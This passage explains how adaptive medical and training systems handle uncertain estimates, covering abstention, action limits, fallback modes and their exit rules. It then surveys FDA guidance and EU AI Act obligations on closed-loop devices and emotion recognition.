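Entropy is zero when the classifier is certain and highest when all classes are equally likely. The adaptive leg classifier in *An Adaptive Classification Strategy for Reliable Locomotion Mode Recognition* had five walking modes, so its maximum entropy was 1.61. It retrained only on decisions with an entropy below 0.6. If the remaining probability is divided equally among the other modes, a decision that gives one mode 90 percent has an entropy of 0.46 and would be used for retraining, while one that gives it 80 percent has an entropy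 of 0.78 and would be excluded.

A system that abstains when its confidence is low would avoid acting in many ambiguous cases, but it would still act on mistakes made with high confidence, such as classifying a grieving trainee as bored. Retraining the system on its high-confidence decisions can then reinforce the error.

Developers also have to specify what a system does when it abstains. A chatbot can ask the user a question, but a powered leg in the middle of a step has to keep doing something. If a system asks too often, people may start to confirm without reading. Nagarajan recommends that studies of AI-assisted brain interfaces report when the system acts alone, asks for confirmation, abstains or returns control. Without this information, a developer could make a decoder look more accurate by having it abstain on the hard cases.

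Limiting the size of an action also protects against confident mistakes, because the limit doesn't depend on the estimate. Suppose a training program can change the difficulty by at most one level a minute and asks the trainee every five minutes whether the level is right. Errors could move her at most five levels before she could object. A smaller limit would protect her better but would also slow useful changes when the estimate was right.

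Downing and colleagues point out that when one of these limits clips an unsafe pulse, it also conceals that the model requested the pulse. A device should therefore log every clipped action, since a rising number would be an early sign of a fault.

When a system's checks give good reason to doubt its estimate, it can switch to a *fallback mode*, a fixed behaviour that doesn't use the estimate. An adaptive brain stimulator could return to constant stimulation, and an insulin pump to a preset dose. According to *Principles of Physiological Closed-Loop Controllers in Neuromodulation*, fallback modes begin when any of the signals that guide the device takes an unexpected value. Patients may also be able to trigger an emergency stop. A pump might reasonably switch to its fallback mode when readings are missing, a residual is large or a finger-prick result disagrees with the sensor.

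The exit rule needs as much care as the entry rule. Suppose the pump enters fallback when the residual exceeds 30 in either direction and leaves it after three small residuals in a row. If the sensor starts reading 40 too low, the residual of −40 correctly triggers fallback. The next three residuals are close to zero because the bias is now constant. The pump then returns to automatic dosing with a faulty sensor. A safer rule would require a finger-prick test before automatic dosing resumes. In general, the exit rule should use evidence that could reveal the original fault.

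For brief faults, the exit threshold should be stricter than the entry threshold, or the device may switch back and forth when a signal hovers near the limit. The user also has to know which mode is active. *Principles of Physiological Closed-Loop Controllers in Neuromodulation* cites an international standard that requires the interface to communicate the system's current state, mode and intent. Without this information, a patient might assume the pump was still adjusting her insulin and fail to do it herself.

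### Legal duties in the US and the EU

The FDA's guidance covers medical devices that measure a patient's body and adjust treatment automatically, such as insulin systems, ventilators and anaesthesia machines guided by EEG. It recommends that manufacturers consider hazards from the patient, the device and the way people use it, and that they test the device with computational models and human users. The recommendations aren't binding, so manufacturers may use another approach that satisfies the law. The guidance gives no specific advice on machine learning, but it recommends that companies whose control algorithms use it discuss their design and test plans with the agency.

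Other American rules are binding. Since 2 February 2026, manufacturers' quality systems have had to follow a revised regulation that incorporates the international standard ISO 13485. Under adverse-event rules, a manufacturer generally has 30 days to report a death or serious injury that its device may have caused or contributed to, or a malfunction that would probably cause such harm if it happened again. The deadline is five working days if the company must act to prevent an unreasonable risk of substantial harm to the public. The reporting duties begin when the manufacturer learns of the event, so they work poorly for a misreading that nobody suspects.

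The EU's AI Act prohibits systems that infer people's emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons. The law firm CMS notes that the Act's prohibitions have been enforceable since 2 February 2025. Where emotion recognition is legal, the organisation using it must tell the people exposed to it, according to Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026). That duty took effect on 2 August 2026 and exempts some systems used to detect or investigate crimes.

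The Act also classes permitted emotion recognition as high-risk, which makes it subject to requirements on risk management, accuracy and human oversight. The 2026 amendment postponed these requirements because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. They now apply from 2 December 2027 for standalone systems and 2 August 2028 for high-risk AI in regulated products. Systems already on the market by the relevant date must comply only if their design later changes significantly, according to the amended text in Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*. Existing systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

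The start date for monitoring after sale is less clear. Articles 72 and 73 require providers of high-risk systems to monitor the systems' performance and report serious incidents. Digital Policy Alert, which tracks regulation, lists these duties as applying since 2 August 2026 to AI in certain regulated products. The amended text postpones the rules that define which systems are high-risk, but not these two articles, so it is uncertain whether the duties have much practical effect yet. The delay matters less for medical devices, which have their own EU rules on monitoring and incident reports.

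Many systems that estimate a user's state fall outside the emotion rules. The Act defines emotion recognition as inferring emotions or intentions from biometric data, such as a face, a voice or a pulse. Its preamble excludes physical states such as pain and fatigue, and gives the detection of drivers' fatigue as an example. A chatbot that infers distress only from typed words also falls outside the definition, because it doesn't use biometric data. The emotion rules therefore don't require its developer to tell users about the inference or measure how often it is wrong, though another part of the Act or medical-device law might.
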